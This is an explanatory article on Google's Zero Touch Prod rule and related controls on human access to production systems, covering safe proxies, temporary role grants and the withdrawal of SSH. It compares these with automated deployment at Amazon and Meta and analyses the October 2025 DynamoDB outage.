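# Zero Touch Prod and operating cloud infrastructure without direct human access

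## What Zero Touch Prod requires and why Google adopted it

Zero Touch Prod is Google's rule that every change to the live computer systems behind its products must be made by automation, checked by software before it takes effect, or made by a person through an emergency route that leaves a record. It rules out the ordinary system administration practice of logging in to a machine and typing commands. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk at an engineering conference in Dublin, sets out the rule and Google's reasons for it. Amazon and Microsoft restrict their own staff in related ways, though the restrictions differ in strength more than the companies' similar language suggests.

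### Production and the people who run it

"Production" means the live systems that serve users, as opposed to the machines on which engineers develop and test software. Google describes its production environment in a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering. Each rack holds tens of machines, racks stand in rows, and one or more rows make up a cluster. No machine is dedicated to a particular product. An engineer submits a job, which is a request to run one or more identical copies of a program. A system named Borg then finds machines for the copies, starts them, monitors them and restarts any that fail. Restarts are frequent because thousands of machines fail in a single cluster in a typical year.

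The chapter's worked example is a service that finds every place where a word occurs in Shakespeare. One copy of the program can answer about 100 queries a second and peak demand is about 3,470, so the service needs 35 copies. Its owners run at least 37 so that it can survive a machine failure during an update. Separate software sends users' requests to clusters that have room for them. Before engineers work on a cluster, they drain it by sending its users' requests elsewhere. They can then stop the job there without users noticing, but the same command causes an outage if the cluster is still serving users.

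Site reliability engineers (SREs), whose job is to keep production services running and change them safely, give such commands. Beekley and Bird (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, describe the work as software engineering applied to operations, with the aim that services grow faster than the staff who run them. They explain that SREs need some access to production because nobody has time to automate every operation or can predict everything an incident will require.

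Direct human access to production at Google traditionally took two forms. One was membership of a production role, the identity under which a job runs. Members can read, change or delete the data that the role owns, and can run programs with its authority (Google, 2024). The other was shell access, a command-line session on a machine, usually over the SSH protocol, in which a person can run any command.

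Administrators mostly use a shell for routine tasks, such as installing a package or restarting a program, but a shell session gives them access to nearly everything the operating system can do. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book on secure systems, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues argue that this makes sessions hard to limit or audit. A log entry that somebody opened a session does not record what they did in it, and a knowledgeable insider can evade many of the tools that record commands.

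### Three ways to cause an outage

Czapiński and Wolafka begin with an engineer who means to stop a service for maintenance in a drained cluster but stops it in a live one. The engineer may have mistyped the cluster's name, pasted the wrong command, or typed the right command into the wrong window. The command is normal and the engineer is authorized to run it, so a permissions check alone would allow it.

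The next scenario involves deliberate harm instead of a mistake, either by an engineer or by an attacker who has stolen an engineer's credentials. Anyone who knows how to keep a service running also knows how to bring it down, and stolen credentials give the attacker the same powers as the engineer.

An engineer then wants to reboot some servers and delete old data, and writes a quick script that logs in to the machines over SSH. Nobody reviews the script, and it has an error in a wildcard (a symbol that stands for any name) or a variable (a placeholder filled in as the script runs). If the variable for a folder's name is empty, for instance, a command to delete that folder can become a command to delete the folder above it. In the talk's version, the script reaches every machine and other data stores. It takes effect at once because nothing limits its speed, and nobody can trace the change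 afterwards.

These are scenarios, not case histories, and the talk gives no count of how many real outages fit each one. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of Google's networks, examined all 103 reports that Google had written on major network failures over two years. In nearly 70 of them, the part of the network that failed was undergoing a management operation, which is any planned work on the network, such as an upgrade, a repair or a software release.

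That figure may include failures that the operation in progress did not cause. Google also wrote a report only the first time a given failure occurred, so the 103 reports are not a sample of all outages. The causes that Govindan and colleagues list include both people carrying out procedures wrongly and bugs in the automation. Their data are therefore better evidence that changing a system is dangerous than that having people make the changes is.

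In *The Zero Touch Network* (2016), Google's network engineers describe a network in which a person states the intended result and software works out the individual changes, then halts and reverses them if the network malfunctions. Barrett and colleagues later described this approach to networks and Zero Touch Prod as parts of one effort to reduce outages by removing people's direct access to production roles.

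### The rule

Czapiński and Wolafka close their 2019 talk by quoting the rule, which they credit to Seth Hettich, formerly a technical lead for production at Google. Every change in production must be "made by automation, prevalidated by software or made via audited break-glass mechanism". "Automation" means that no person takes part when the change happens. "Prevalidated" covers changes that a person starts but software checks first, often inside a safe proxy, a service that runs permitted commands on a person's behalf. "Break-glass", a term borrowed from fire alarms, means emergency access for when the normal controls fail or are too slow.

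Among the scenarios, the rule works best against honest mistakes. One safety check given as an example in the talk prevents a service from being stopped while user traffic is still configured to reach it, which would catch the mistyped cluster name. The cleanup script would not be allowed to run as written. Its author would have to turn it into reviewed automation, with a limit on how many machines it could affect at a time.

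Malice is harder to guard against. Checks limit what an attacker can do, but an attacker could also use the emergency route, and an audit may discover this only after the damage. The talk proposes requiring a second person's approval for risky actions, but the rule's wording doesn't include that requirement. The wording also doesn't cover an engineer who only reads data, such as one who copies users' private data out of a service without changing anything in production. Czapiński and Wolafka propose putting access to user data behind safe proxies as well, so the protection in this case comes from the tools rather than the rule's wording.

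In 2024 Google described Zero Touch Prod as a goal for routine maintenance and acknowledged that individual services might need more time to adopt its latest controls. Beekley and Bird treat the rule as an order of preference, in which engineers use automation wherever it exists and a more manual method only with good reason. They doubt that their team will ever get to zero human access. Google estimates that the rule could have prevented about 13% of the outages it evaluated or made them less severe.

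### The arithmetic of staff risk

Czapiński and Wolafka argue that even a company with careful engineers has reason to adopt Zero Touch Prod, because on-call work gives so many people potentially dangerous access. They assume that a healthy on-call rotation has two people on duty at a time and each person on duty a third of the time, which takes six people. Adding one spare brings this to seven, or 14 across two sites. If every service has its own rotation, 100 services need 1,400 people with that access.

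Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that leads to a major outage. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that none of n people makes one is 0.999^n, so the chance of at least one major outage is 1 − 0.999^n. The talk gives the results for one service and for a hundred, and the rows between are calculated with the same formula.

| Services | People with access | Chance of at least one major outage |
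|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 140 | 13% |
| 50 | 700 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,400 | 75% |

The model assumes that all engineers are equally risky, but this matters little. If a tenth of the 1,400 carried all the risk, at 1% each, the chance of at least one outage would still be about 75%. The assumption that engineers make mistakes independently matters more. They share tools, instructions and bad habits, so their mistakes may come in clusters, which would make at least one outage less likely than the table shows and several together more likely. The 0.1% is also an assumption, and Czapiński and Wolafka do not say whether it applies to a week, a year or a career.

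The jump from 1.4% to 75% compares one service with a hundred. A company with a hundred services should expect more outages than a company with one, whatever causes them, and each service still faces the same 1.4% risk. The calculation therefore shows that hiring careful people is not enough at Google's size, but not that access by people is worse than the alternatives. Engineers so reliable that a team of 14 would almost never cause a major outage will cause an average of 1.4 in a group of 1,400. If access grows in step with the number of services, it also works against the SREs' aim of having services grow faster than the staff.

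The calculation leaves out the risk from the automation that replaces people. Czapiński and Wolafka concede that automation makes mistakes too, but claim that these are easier to fix because a team has to correct a program only once, whereas people join and leave all the time. That is a fair reason to expect automation to err less often as it matures, but it doesn't address the risk that one faulty program could spread an error across a hundred services that separate teams would otherwise run. A proper comparison would set the 75% beside the chance that the shared automation causes a major outage over the same period, a figure the talk doesn't include.

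### Three different claims about human access

Phrases such as "zero touch" and "no human access" can refer to at least three claims, and readers can easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

As Hettich worded it, Zero Touch Prod means that no change happens outside a controlled path. People may still start changes, and may even hold permanent permission to do so, as long as each change is checked by software or logged in an emergency record.

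Under a policy of no standing access, people normally hold no special permissions over production and must request them for a limited time. Microsoft says that, by default, its staff have no standing privileged access to Microsoft 365, its online office software, and gain it only through approvals that restrict both the task and the time. Staff accounts do keep limited read access to system metadata for troubleshooting. Google pursues the same goal with a set of controls it calls No Persons, which is separate from its rule on changes. Beekley and Bird report that nobody on their team has "ambient unilateral access", meaning permanent access that one person can use without anyone's approval.

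A company can meet either of these requirements without meeting the other. For example, it could abolish permanent permissions but still approve one-hour sessions in which an engineer can run any command, including the disastrous cleanup script.

The strongest claim is that staff have no technical means of access. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, makes this claim about Nitro, the system beneath the virtual machines it rents to customers. Nitro has no mechanism for anyone to log in to the host machines or read customers' data on them, regardless of seniority or urgency. The claim covers only access, and AWS staff still maintain and change the machines through a limited set of logged commands, none of which can reach customer data.

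Zero Touch Prod itself covers only changes to production. Removing standing access and building systems without a login are further steps, and a company need not take the three in that order. In *The Path to Zero Touch Production*, a security practitioner's guide for other companies, McCarthy (2024) calls the rule a "Google-ism" and puts it last of five stages. The guide introduces temporary access two stages earlier, by the time a company has about 500 engineers, because it lets a security team gradually make risky access less convenient without removing it. A company can also set different restrictions for different systems. AWS says that operators have no technical means of reaching customer data in several of its core services. For other systems, it promises that staff will have the minimum access their task requires, for only as long as they need it, and that their use of it will be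 logged.

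## How automation makes changes, and how it fails

A routine change to production is a new version of a program or its settings. At Google, Amazon and Meta, once an engineer's change is approved, software usually installs it on all the machines that need it, without anyone logging in to them. Google has published more detail about the checks before a program starts, and Amazon about the gradual rollout that follows.

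### From reviewed code to a running program

Suppose an engineer corrects the way the Shakespeare search service handles apostrophes. At Google, at least one other engineer must approve the change. A build system then turns the source code into a program, in an environment isolated from the engineers who request builds. It also produces a signed certificate, called provenance, that lists the source code, the other code the build used, the build settings and a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished program. If anyone alters the program afterwards, the signature is no longer valid.

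When someone asks Borg to run the new version, Borg's central controller first checks with a system described in Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*. By default, the check has three requirements. The program must trace back to human-readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months. That code must come from a specified place in the company's repository, which generally means somebody reviewed it. The job's configuration must have gone through the same review, so an engineer can't change a setting at the last minute without review.

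If the job passes, the controller issues the credentials that the job uses to prove its identity to other services, and Borg starts the job. If the job fails, Borg refuses to start it, even when the person asking has permission to run jobs for that service. Borg launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged copies of programs) a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025) in *How Google Does It*, so people could not make these checks by hand. They add that a policy can require several independent signatures. An attacker who took over the vulnerability scanner, for example, would still have to get past the other checks.

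Each service has its own policy, and changing a policy requires a review. Services that hold no sensitive data can have looser policies or none, partly because the full check can slow down experiments. At least once a day, Google also compares running jobs with their current policies. This comparison catches jobs that engineers started through the emergency override, but it only notifies the service's owners and does not stop the jobs.

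Binary Authorization for Borg verifies where a program came from, but not whether it should be running now. Czapiński and Wolafka point out two harmful things that an authorized engineer could still do alone. The engineer could turn the job off, which involves no new program for the system to check, or go back to an old version with a known security hole. The old version passes the check because it came from reviewed source code and still has a valid signature. Banning all old versions would be a poor remedy, because going back to the previous version is also the standard way to undo a bad release.

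Google partly closes this gap with safe proxies, which require a second person to approve risky commands. Its examples of risky commands include turning down a service and deleting data, but not reverting to an older version.

Review has limits too, because any reviewer can approve a mistake, and Google often lacks the same review controls for every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports. A program can therefore pass every check and still fail when people use it.

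### From one machine to all of them

Amazon addresses that problem by exposing a few users to a new version first. Clare Liguori, a software engineer at AWS, explained the method in a 2020 article, *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, which AWS (2021) attached to its comments to NIST, the US standards agency. Code review is normally the last time an engineer examines a change before customers use it, so reviewers also check whether existing alarms would detect a fault and whether the change can be undone. Once they approve it, a pipeline (a fixed series of automated steps) takes over.

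The pipeline builds the program, tests it and runs it in several trial environments, the last as similar to production as possible. In production, it first deploys to "one box", usually a single virtual machine or container that serves at most 10% of the requests in its area. It then replaces the remaining copies in batches, with no more than a third of them out of service at a time.

The safe size of a batch depends on spare capacity. The Shakespeare service needs 35 copies at its busiest and runs 37, so it can replace only one at a time and still survive a machine failure. To replace a third of its copies at once, it would need about 52. Amazon can use large batches because it already gives each service enough capacity to survive the loss of an availability zone, an isolated group of data centers within a geographic region.

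The pipeline also deploys to regions in waves. It starts with a region that gets few requests, where a fault would affect few customers, then deploys to a busy one, where customers are likely to exercise all the new code. Later waves cover several regions in parallel. After each stage, the pipeline pauses to check for problems that take time to appear. The pause lasts at least an hour after a one-box stage, 12 hours after the first regional wave and two to four hours after later waves. The pipeline may also wait for a minimum number of requests, because an hour without anyone using a new feature gives little evidence that it works. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

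Throughout this time, an alarm monitors errors, slow responses and overloaded machines. If it goes off, the deployment system restores the previous version, often before the on-call engineer starts to respond. The one-box stage also has its own alarm because averages across the whole service would hide its faults. If the new code failed one request in 20 on a machine serving 10% of the traffic, the overall error rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

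Amazon's pipelines do not start new deployments while a serious alarm is active. Most also avoid deploying at night, on weekends and on holidays, because on-call engineers take longer to respond then. An ordinary deployment is "hands-off", but Amazon still plans for people to step in when automatic rollback isn't enough.

Both companies enforce code review with software, but at different points. Amazon's pipeline blocks unreviewed code. Google checks jobs when they start, so it also catches unreviewed programs that engineers submit directly to Borg.

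### Limits on what automation may do

A program with administrator privileges can do the same damage as a human administrator, but much faster. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend restricting automation through authority delegation, safety checks and rate limiting.

Authority delegation means an automated system can change only the things it manages. The system that updates the Shakespeare service, for instance, could not change an email service's jobs. If its instructions named the email service by mistake, the change would be refused, which would prevent an outage. The restriction does not stop the system from damaging the things it is supposed to manage.

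Safety checks come from a separate system that other automation must consult before it acts. This system refuses requests to stop a service that has user traffic, and it can also account for other changes in progress. For example, if three maintenance programs may each reboot 5% of the machines at a time, they could take down 15% together without any of them exceeding its own limit. A shared check would count the total and refuse some of the requests. The same system can freeze all changes during an outage.

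Rate limiting controls how fast a change spreads, so that a bad one damages only part of production before someone stops it. The limit can vary with traffic. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta updates FrontFaaS, the platform that runs the code behind its web pages. FrontFaaS occupies more than half a million machines and receives a new version every three hours. When traffic is heavy, its update software replaces fewer copies at once, and deployments are about three times faster at quiet times than at peak.

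A slow rollout is useful only if the fault appears before the rollout ends. Grubic and colleagues found that deployments at Meta tended to fail either very early or very late. Some faults, such as a slight slowdown, become noticeable only when a new version runs on many machines.

### How much deployment is automatic

Palatin and Beyer write in *Prodspec and Annealing* that Google had begun to outgrow simple automated procedures by 2013. Its newer tools start from a description of what production should look like and work out the changes needed to get there. This approach maintains most of Google's production, according to the abstract of a Google talk at the @Scale engineering conference, which gives no percentage.

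Meta reported that in 2023, 97% of its pipelines for services that run in containers deployed new versions without human approval after code review, compared with 12% of services in early 2018. Of the pipelines in 2023, 55% deployed every code change as soon as it passed its tests, and 42% deployed on a fixed schedule, mostly daily or weekly.

The 97% figure counts each pipeline equally, regardless of the size of its service. Among the largest services, which together use 80% of Meta's computing capacity, the share was 71.8%. Most of the others required a person to confirm the final stage. Grubic and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of writing health checks that catch real faults in complex services without raising false alarms. In 41.3% of deployments of the largest services, a health check reported a problem and a person let the deployment continue anyway, compared with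 11.5% for services in general.

Over three weeks in 2023, about 5.4% of ordinary service deployments at Meta failed, most of them early enough to do little or no harm. Developers later reversed or patched 0.92% of the deployments that had finished successfully, or 3.14% for the largest services. These two percentages are upper limits on the share of deployments with faults that the checks missed, because developers sometimes reverse a release for other reasons. Meta's engineers deployed very little by hand at the time, so the data don't show whether people made more mistakes than the automation that replaced them.

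### The October 2025 DynamoDB outage

Automation also changes production between software releases, for example by adding machines and redirecting traffic. A fault in such automation caused a major AWS outage on October 19 and 20, 2025. The outage began in the Northern Virginia region in DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and other AWS services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into the IP addresses that computers use to connect. DynamoDB has several of these names, called endpoints, and each leads to a large and changing set of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs that keep the DNS records up to date. The Planner repeatedly produces a plan that lists the machines behind each endpoint and the share of traffic each machine should receive, and the Enactor applies it. Three independent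 copies of the Enactor run in separate availability zones, so updates continue if one fails.

The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when separate processes happen to act in a particular order. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published a machine-made transcript of a talk in which Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained that order with invented plan numbers. With two of the Enactors labeled A and B, the sequence was as follows:

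1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and begins to apply it to one endpoint after another.
2. Only one Enactor at a time may update an endpoint. Enactor A fails to get its turn several times in a row and has to wait longer after each attempt.
3. The Planner meanwhile produces many newer plans. Enactor B applies plan 145 to every endpoint and then starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
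4. Enactor A at last gets its turn at DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It does not repeat its earlier check, which plan 110 would now fail.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The main endpoint now has no IP addresses at all.

The next plan should have repaired the damage quickly. But each update also had to save the current plan as a fallback, in a transaction that either succeeded completely or changed nothing. The current plan no longer existed, and the Enactors' code could not handle its absence, so every update failed and engineers had to repair the records manually.

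The following times are Pacific Daylight Time and come from AWS.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, October 19 | The main endpoint loses its IP addresses and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 AM, October 20 | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary measures reconnect some internal services and repair key tools |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
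| 2:40 AM | The last stored copies of the empty record expire and customers can connect again |
| 5:28 AM | New virtual machines begin to start again, though many requests still fail |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover in the load balancers |
| 1:50 PM | Virtual machines start normally |
| 2:20 PM | The outage ends |

DynamoDB was back in under three hours, but the outage lasted more than 14. Much of the extra time was spent recovering other automation that failed to recover by itself. The software that manages the physical servers behind Amazon's virtual machines keeps a temporary claim on each server, which it must renew through DynamoDB every few minutes. While DynamoDB was down, virtual machines already running kept working, but the claims gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many claims at once that attempts timed out before they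 finished, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers cleared the queue by limiting new requests and restarting some of the management servers.

The load balancers, which spread traffic among machines, then ran health checks on new virtual machines before the machines' network settings had arrived. Some machines failed the checks, and the load balancers took them out of service. As these failures mounted, an automatic failover removed more capacity, much of it healthy. Engineers restored this capacity by switching the failover off.

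Authority delegation would not have prevented the original fault, since the Enactors changed only records they were supposed to manage. A safety check could have prevented it by blocking the deletion of a plan in use, just as a check can block the shutdown of a service with user traffic. The DNS system also lacked the gradual rollout that Amazon's pipelines apply to new software, so one update could affect DynamoDB's main endpoint for an entire region, with no small first stage to reveal an error. AWS promised additional protection against incorrect plans and a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover.

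### Whether automation's mistakes are easier to fix

The aftermath of the DynamoDB outage gives some support to Czapiński and Wolafka's claim that a team has to correct a program only once. The same fault was present in every AWS region. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard reports that his team had a validated fix by October 22 and had installed it worldwide by October 28. Training is unlikely to rid every engineer in a company of a bad habit as quickly or completely.

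AWS was also able to disable the faulty automation, the Planner and Enactors, in all regions within hours, before engineers fully understood the race condition. The existing DNS records stayed in place. The main drawback was that the team couldn't readily add capacity, but it had no urgent need to.

Restoring service during the outage was much harder. Hundreds of alarms went off in Howard's part of the DynamoDB team alone. One pointed directly to the cause, but engineers took 15 minutes to find it among the rest. The DNS records had long machine-generated identifiers that tired people struggled to tell apart. Many of the repair tools relied on the Enactor, the component that had failed, so engineers chose to fix some of the tools first.

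Meta's deployment system, Conveyor, has the same kind of dependency. It installs its own updates, so if it breaks, it can't deploy its own fix. Meta therefore lets engineers bypass it and give commands directly to the system that manages the machines. When automation can fail this way, people still need to know how to work without it, even though they get few chances to practice.

The idea that a program needs correcting "only once" also assumes that the program stays the same. After the outage, Howard's team built a formal model, a mathematical description that software can use to explore the possible sequences of events. They found that the original design did not contain the race and that small later changes to the code had introduced it. Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch it, since a test might run a million times without producing the order of events that triggers it. Like staff,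 programs change over time, and a later change can bring back an error that an earlier one removed.

Some of those changes are attempts to make a system more reliable. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) identifies five protective features that combined to cause the failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock that made them take turns, the clean-up of old plans, the all-or-nothing updates and the fallback record. Each was a sensible defense against a particular kind of failure, but nobody had foreseen the one they caused together.

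A fix also doesn't help until it is deployed. Grubic and colleagues mention a Facebook outage in 2014. Engineers had found the cause and fixed it in the source code two months earlier, but nobody had deployed the new version. Frequent automated releases make such delays less likely, but they also help spread errors in code that many services share. Meta's developers report roughly one bug a day in such code to Conveyor, and about 15% of these bugs affect more than 10,000 programs. Conveyor then cancels the release of every affected program it can identify, about 14% of all programs awaiting deployment.

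The speakers' claim is therefore better supported for removing a known fault than for restoring service while the fault is causing damage. One outage can't show which kind of mistake is more common. Manual operation was also not a realistic alternative for DynamoDB, because AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for the service and updates them constantly.

Slower automation was a more realistic option. Howard's team found that most of the new plans added capacity or shifted traffic in ways that could have been spread over hours, and that with fewer plans the race condition would never have appeared. The team has considered a slow route for everyday changes and a fast one for emergencies. But engineers would seldom use the fast route, and might discover only in an emergency that it no longer worked.

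## How Google engineers act without a shell or standing access

When automation breaks or doesn't exist for a task, engineers have to act on production themselves. Google lets most of them do this without logging in to the machines. Their commands go through safe proxies, which check each request before running it. When a proxy can't do what's needed, an engineer can ask to join a production role for a limited time.

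### Stopping a job through the Tool Proxy

Google's staff do most administrative work with command-line tools, which they run by typing commands. Some of these tools can turn off a server. Google judged that finding every such tool and adding logging and approval to each would be difficult and expensive, so it built the Tool Proxy, a safe proxy that runs existing tools on engineers' behalf.

Suppose an engineer wants to stop a Borg job. Without the proxy, the command would begin with `borg kill`. With it, the engineer types the name of a small client program and the proxy's address first:

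`tool-proxy-cli --proxy_address admin-proxy borg kill ...`

The command then goes through these steps:

1. The client program sends the command to the proxy over the network.
2. The proxy logs the request, and also logs each check that follows.
3. The proxy consults its policy and confirms that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group.
4. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in another group, the administrators' leads.
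5. If a lead approves, the proxy runs the command and waits for it to finish.
6. The proxy sends back whatever the tool printed, including error messages, with a return code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded.

In the design that Czapiński and Wolafka presented, a separate approval service handles the fourth step by notifying the people who can approve the request. The engineer eventually sees the same output as if they had run the tool directly. The log records the command, who ran it, when and why.

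A short policy controls the process. The sample in Google's book has eight fields.

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `proxy_role` | `admin-proxy` | The identity of the proxy that the policy governs |
| `tools` | `borg` | The tools that the proxy may run, here only Borg's |
| `mpm` | `client@live` | The software package that contains the tool, and the label of the version to use |
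| `binary_in_mpm` | `borg` | The program to run from that package |
| `any_command` | `true` | Engineers may give the tool any instruction, not just those on a list |
| `allow` | `group:admin` | The people who may make requests |
| `require_mpa_approval_from` | `group:admin-leads` | The people who may approve them |
| `unit_tests` | `file.borgcfg up`, `ALLOW` | A test command and the decision that the policy should produce |

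MPM, the Midas Package Manager, distributes software to Google's production machines. According to Google's *Release Engineering*, every package is signed, and a label such as "live" can move from one version to the next. When the label moves, the proxy starts using the new version without a policy change. The proxy takes the program from the package, not from the engineer's workstation, so an engineer can't substitute an altered copy of the tool.

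The sample policy permits every instruction that the `borg` tool accepts and doesn't distinguish a drained cluster from a live one. If someone mistypes a cluster name, the lead has to catch the mistake unless a separate safety check refuses the command. The only test confirms that the policy allows a permitted command. A policy that mistakenly let everyone in the company stop jobs would also pass, so a careful author would add tests for requests that the proxy should refuse.

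Google modified the server that receives Borg commands so that it accepts administrative actions only from `admin-proxy` and refuses direct connections except in emergencies. Otherwise, an engineer in a hurry or an attacker with stolen credentials could bypass the proxy by leaving out the first part of the command. The restriction also makes the log more useful as evidence, because a missing entry shows that nobody gave a command only if every command had to go through the proxy.

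### Narrow APIs and general proxies

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests a program accepts from other programs. Barrett and colleagues show why an API's size matters by comparing ways to send a new configuration file to a group of web servers.

A program could log in to each server over SSH, write the file and restart the web server. The same login would let the program shut the web server down permanently, replace it with different software or read any data available to it. A bug in the program could bring down all the web servers at once.

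A safer way is to give each server a short script that accepts a configuration file, checks it and restarts the web server. An SSH setting can restrict a key to running only this script. The script is then an API with a single operation, and a log of each file's cryptographic fingerprint is enough to reconstruct what the caller did.

An attacker who took over the delivery program could still send a harmful configuration. Barrett and colleagues suggest having a separate system sign the files, so that the web servers reject any that the delivery program forged.

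Google prefers narrow APIs wherever a team can predict what it will need. Some teams had used SSH only to run a few commands from a playbook (written instructions for a known problem) or to collect data in a predictable format. Google gave them APIs for those tasks.

A team that investigates unfamiliar failures can't list in advance every command it will need. For these teams, Google installs on the machine a small program that can run any command but takes requests only from a proxy operated by a security team. The proxy checks each command separately and can allow or refuse it based on its arguments, the reason given, the number of similar recent requests and whether a second person has approved. A team can write rules for the commands in its playbooks and still run an unexpected one if a colleague approves it. An ordinary shell, by contrast, mainly controls access at login, and the person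 can then run one command after another.

Some requests don't need a colleague's approval. For example, Google's policies can require approval to delete files but not to list how much computing capacity a service is using. Without such exemptions, engineers would spend much of an investigation waiting for permission to view information.

Approving an arbitrary command also gives weaker assurance than approving a specific operation through a narrow API. An approver knows what "restart this web server" will do, but must open and read a script to know what running it will do. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend attaching approvals to small, specific operations where possible, and keeping approval of broad access for unusual work that has no dedicated tool.

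### Temporary membership of a production role

Safe proxies are part of No Persons (NoPe), Google's controls on staff access to production services. Google applies the controls more or less strictly depending on how sensitive a service is and how ready it is for them. Under the strictest controls, nobody permanently belongs to a production role or uses one directly, and every request for privileged access needs a reason and another person's approval. Google also reviews the requests afterwards to find out why people needed access.

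The approval rule is called multi-party authorization. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google also requires the stated reason to refer to an ongoing production emergency. Barrett and colleagues advise companies to collect reasons in a form that software can check, such as a ticket number, rather than as a typed explanation such as "debugging". If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, for example, software can confirm that the worker has an open case from that customer.

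With access on demand, engineers are eligible for a role instead of being permanent members of it. An eligible engineer normally has none of the role's permissions. To get them, the engineer submits a request with a reason. If another authorized person approves it, the engineer becomes a member of the role for a limited period, typically less than a day, after which the membership expires automatically.

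Google grants role membership as an exception to the ban on using roles directly, for work that the safe proxies don't cover. It reports that these proxies have largely removed the need for such grants, and that it reserves grants of its most sensitive roles for emergencies.

Google compares access on demand to sudo, a Unix command that lets a person run a command with another account's permissions. Administrators use sudo so that their everyday account can do little harm, even if they accidentally type a command to delete all the data. Access on demand gives engineers the same protection between grants. It also requires a business reason and a colleague's approval, which sudo does not, and the extra permissions end at a fixed time.

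Sudo can be stricter than a grant in one respect, because an administrator can configure it to allow a single command, whereas a grant gives the user all of the role's permissions. While the grant lasts, a mistyped command is as dangerous as one typed by a permanent member.

Temporary grants therefore reduce the risk from stolen credentials more than the risk of accidents. Suppose a team of 14 needs one eight-hour grant a week. With permanent membership, 14 accounts would hold the role's powers for all 168 hours, or 2,352 account-hours. The grant reduces this to eight account-hours, about 0.3% of the original total. An attacker who steals one engineer's credentials at a random moment probably won't get the role. The risk of accidents falls much less, because people make most of their mistakes while using their access, and they still use it during those eight hours.

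Google periodically audits the pattern of requests for each role. For foundational services, such as the systems that manage identities and permissions, grants are so rare that a security team examines every one. Reviewers check that the access was valid and look for the missing tool that would have made it unnecessary. If engineers keep joining a role to make the same repair, someone should build an API for that repair.

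Barrett and colleagues describe a similar division of labor for reviewing emergency access. A team might review the past week's uses at its regular meeting, where colleagues know the work well enough to notice that someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. A central group looks for outside attackers, who may do only one or two odd things in each team's systems. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that takes audits seriously, reviewers can start approving uses without scrutiny and emergency access can become routine.

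### How Google withdrew SSH

Google used to administer its machines over SSH. With Borg, most staff no longer needed to reach the machines that ran their programs, but shell access survived because engineers sometimes had to examine a machine directly to debug it. A shell was also a good way to learn how the layers of the system fit together, and a fallback because the more advanced tools might not work in an unforeseen disaster.

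Anyone with a shell on a production service could change how a running program behaved, copy its credentials, or use them to regain access later. Google first put SSH under central control and monitoring, then took it away from most people.

The central control was HIBA, or Host Identity Based Authorization. Google's *Announcing HIBA* (2021), published with the public release of the code, explains the problem HIBA solves. In a conventional SSH setup, each machine keeps its own list of the passwords, keys or usernames it accepts, so to change who may log in, someone has to access every machine and edit its list.

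HIBA moves the access decision to a certificate authority, a central service that issues signed digital certificates. A user's certificate contains grants, such as permission to enter an organization's machines in Seattle. Each machine has a certificate that lists details such as its owner and location. When the user connects, the machine compares the two certificates and admits the user only if the machine meets every condition in a grant. A grant doesn't restrict any detail it omits, so one with few conditions gives access to many machines.

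The machine makes this comparison without contacting any other service, so the system can work when much else has failed. Google's *HIBA* documentation recommends it for last-resort access for this reason. However, a machine may still accept someone for a while after they have lost their permission, so the documentation advises using certificates that expire quickly.

The public version of HIBA controls who can log in to a machine, but not what they do there. Inside Google, the machine and a central proxy both logged each attempt to connect, and software checked the commands people ran for malicious behavior. Google concluded that this was not enough, because detection is reactive and people can evade it or disguise what they are doing.

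An alert about a deletion may arrive after the data is gone, and monitoring doesn't stop an honest engineer from making a typo. Barrett and colleagues point out that even a full transcript can be hard to audit. Some programs redraw the whole screen, so an auditor has to replay the session to understand it. Several sessions can also share one connection, with their contents mixed together.

Google then ended unilateral shell access to production for most staff and moved their work to narrow APIs and proxies. A few low-level infrastructure teams kept shells but need a colleague's approval to use them. Other engineers debug through the proxies and use emergency access for disaster recovery. Google names no replacement for the shell as a teaching tool, although development teams can still use one on test machines. The lack of a replacement matters if higher-level tools fail and engineers need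 to understand the layers below, as AWS's engineers did during the DynamoDB outage.

### Weaknesses of the proxies

Apart from the work of maintaining them, the most obvious problem with safe proxies is that each one is a single point of failure. If a proxy stops, engineers lose their normal way to act on everything behind it. To reduce this risk, Google runs several copies of each proxy. It also makes sure that the systems a proxy depends on meet agreed reliability standards, and that the teams responsible for those systems have a documented emergency contact.

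Extra copies help when a machine fails, but not when all of them share a bug or rely on the same broken service. Google usually runs the Tool Proxy as a Borg job, so a serious failure of Borg could disable the tool that engineers would use to repair Borg. Czapiński and Wolafka set out what to do in such cases:

- If the approval service is down, engineers can ask the team that runs it for help, or request to act alone with a written reason, which should probably alert security staff.
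- If something else that the proxy depends on is down, the proxy's own SREs can switch it to an emergency mode, in which it might store its logs locally, for example.
- If the proxy itself is down, engineers can request temporary membership of the production groups that used to have direct access.

Engineers can no longer act alone on Google's foundational services. Even emergency access now requires another person's approval, except when Google has locked itself out.

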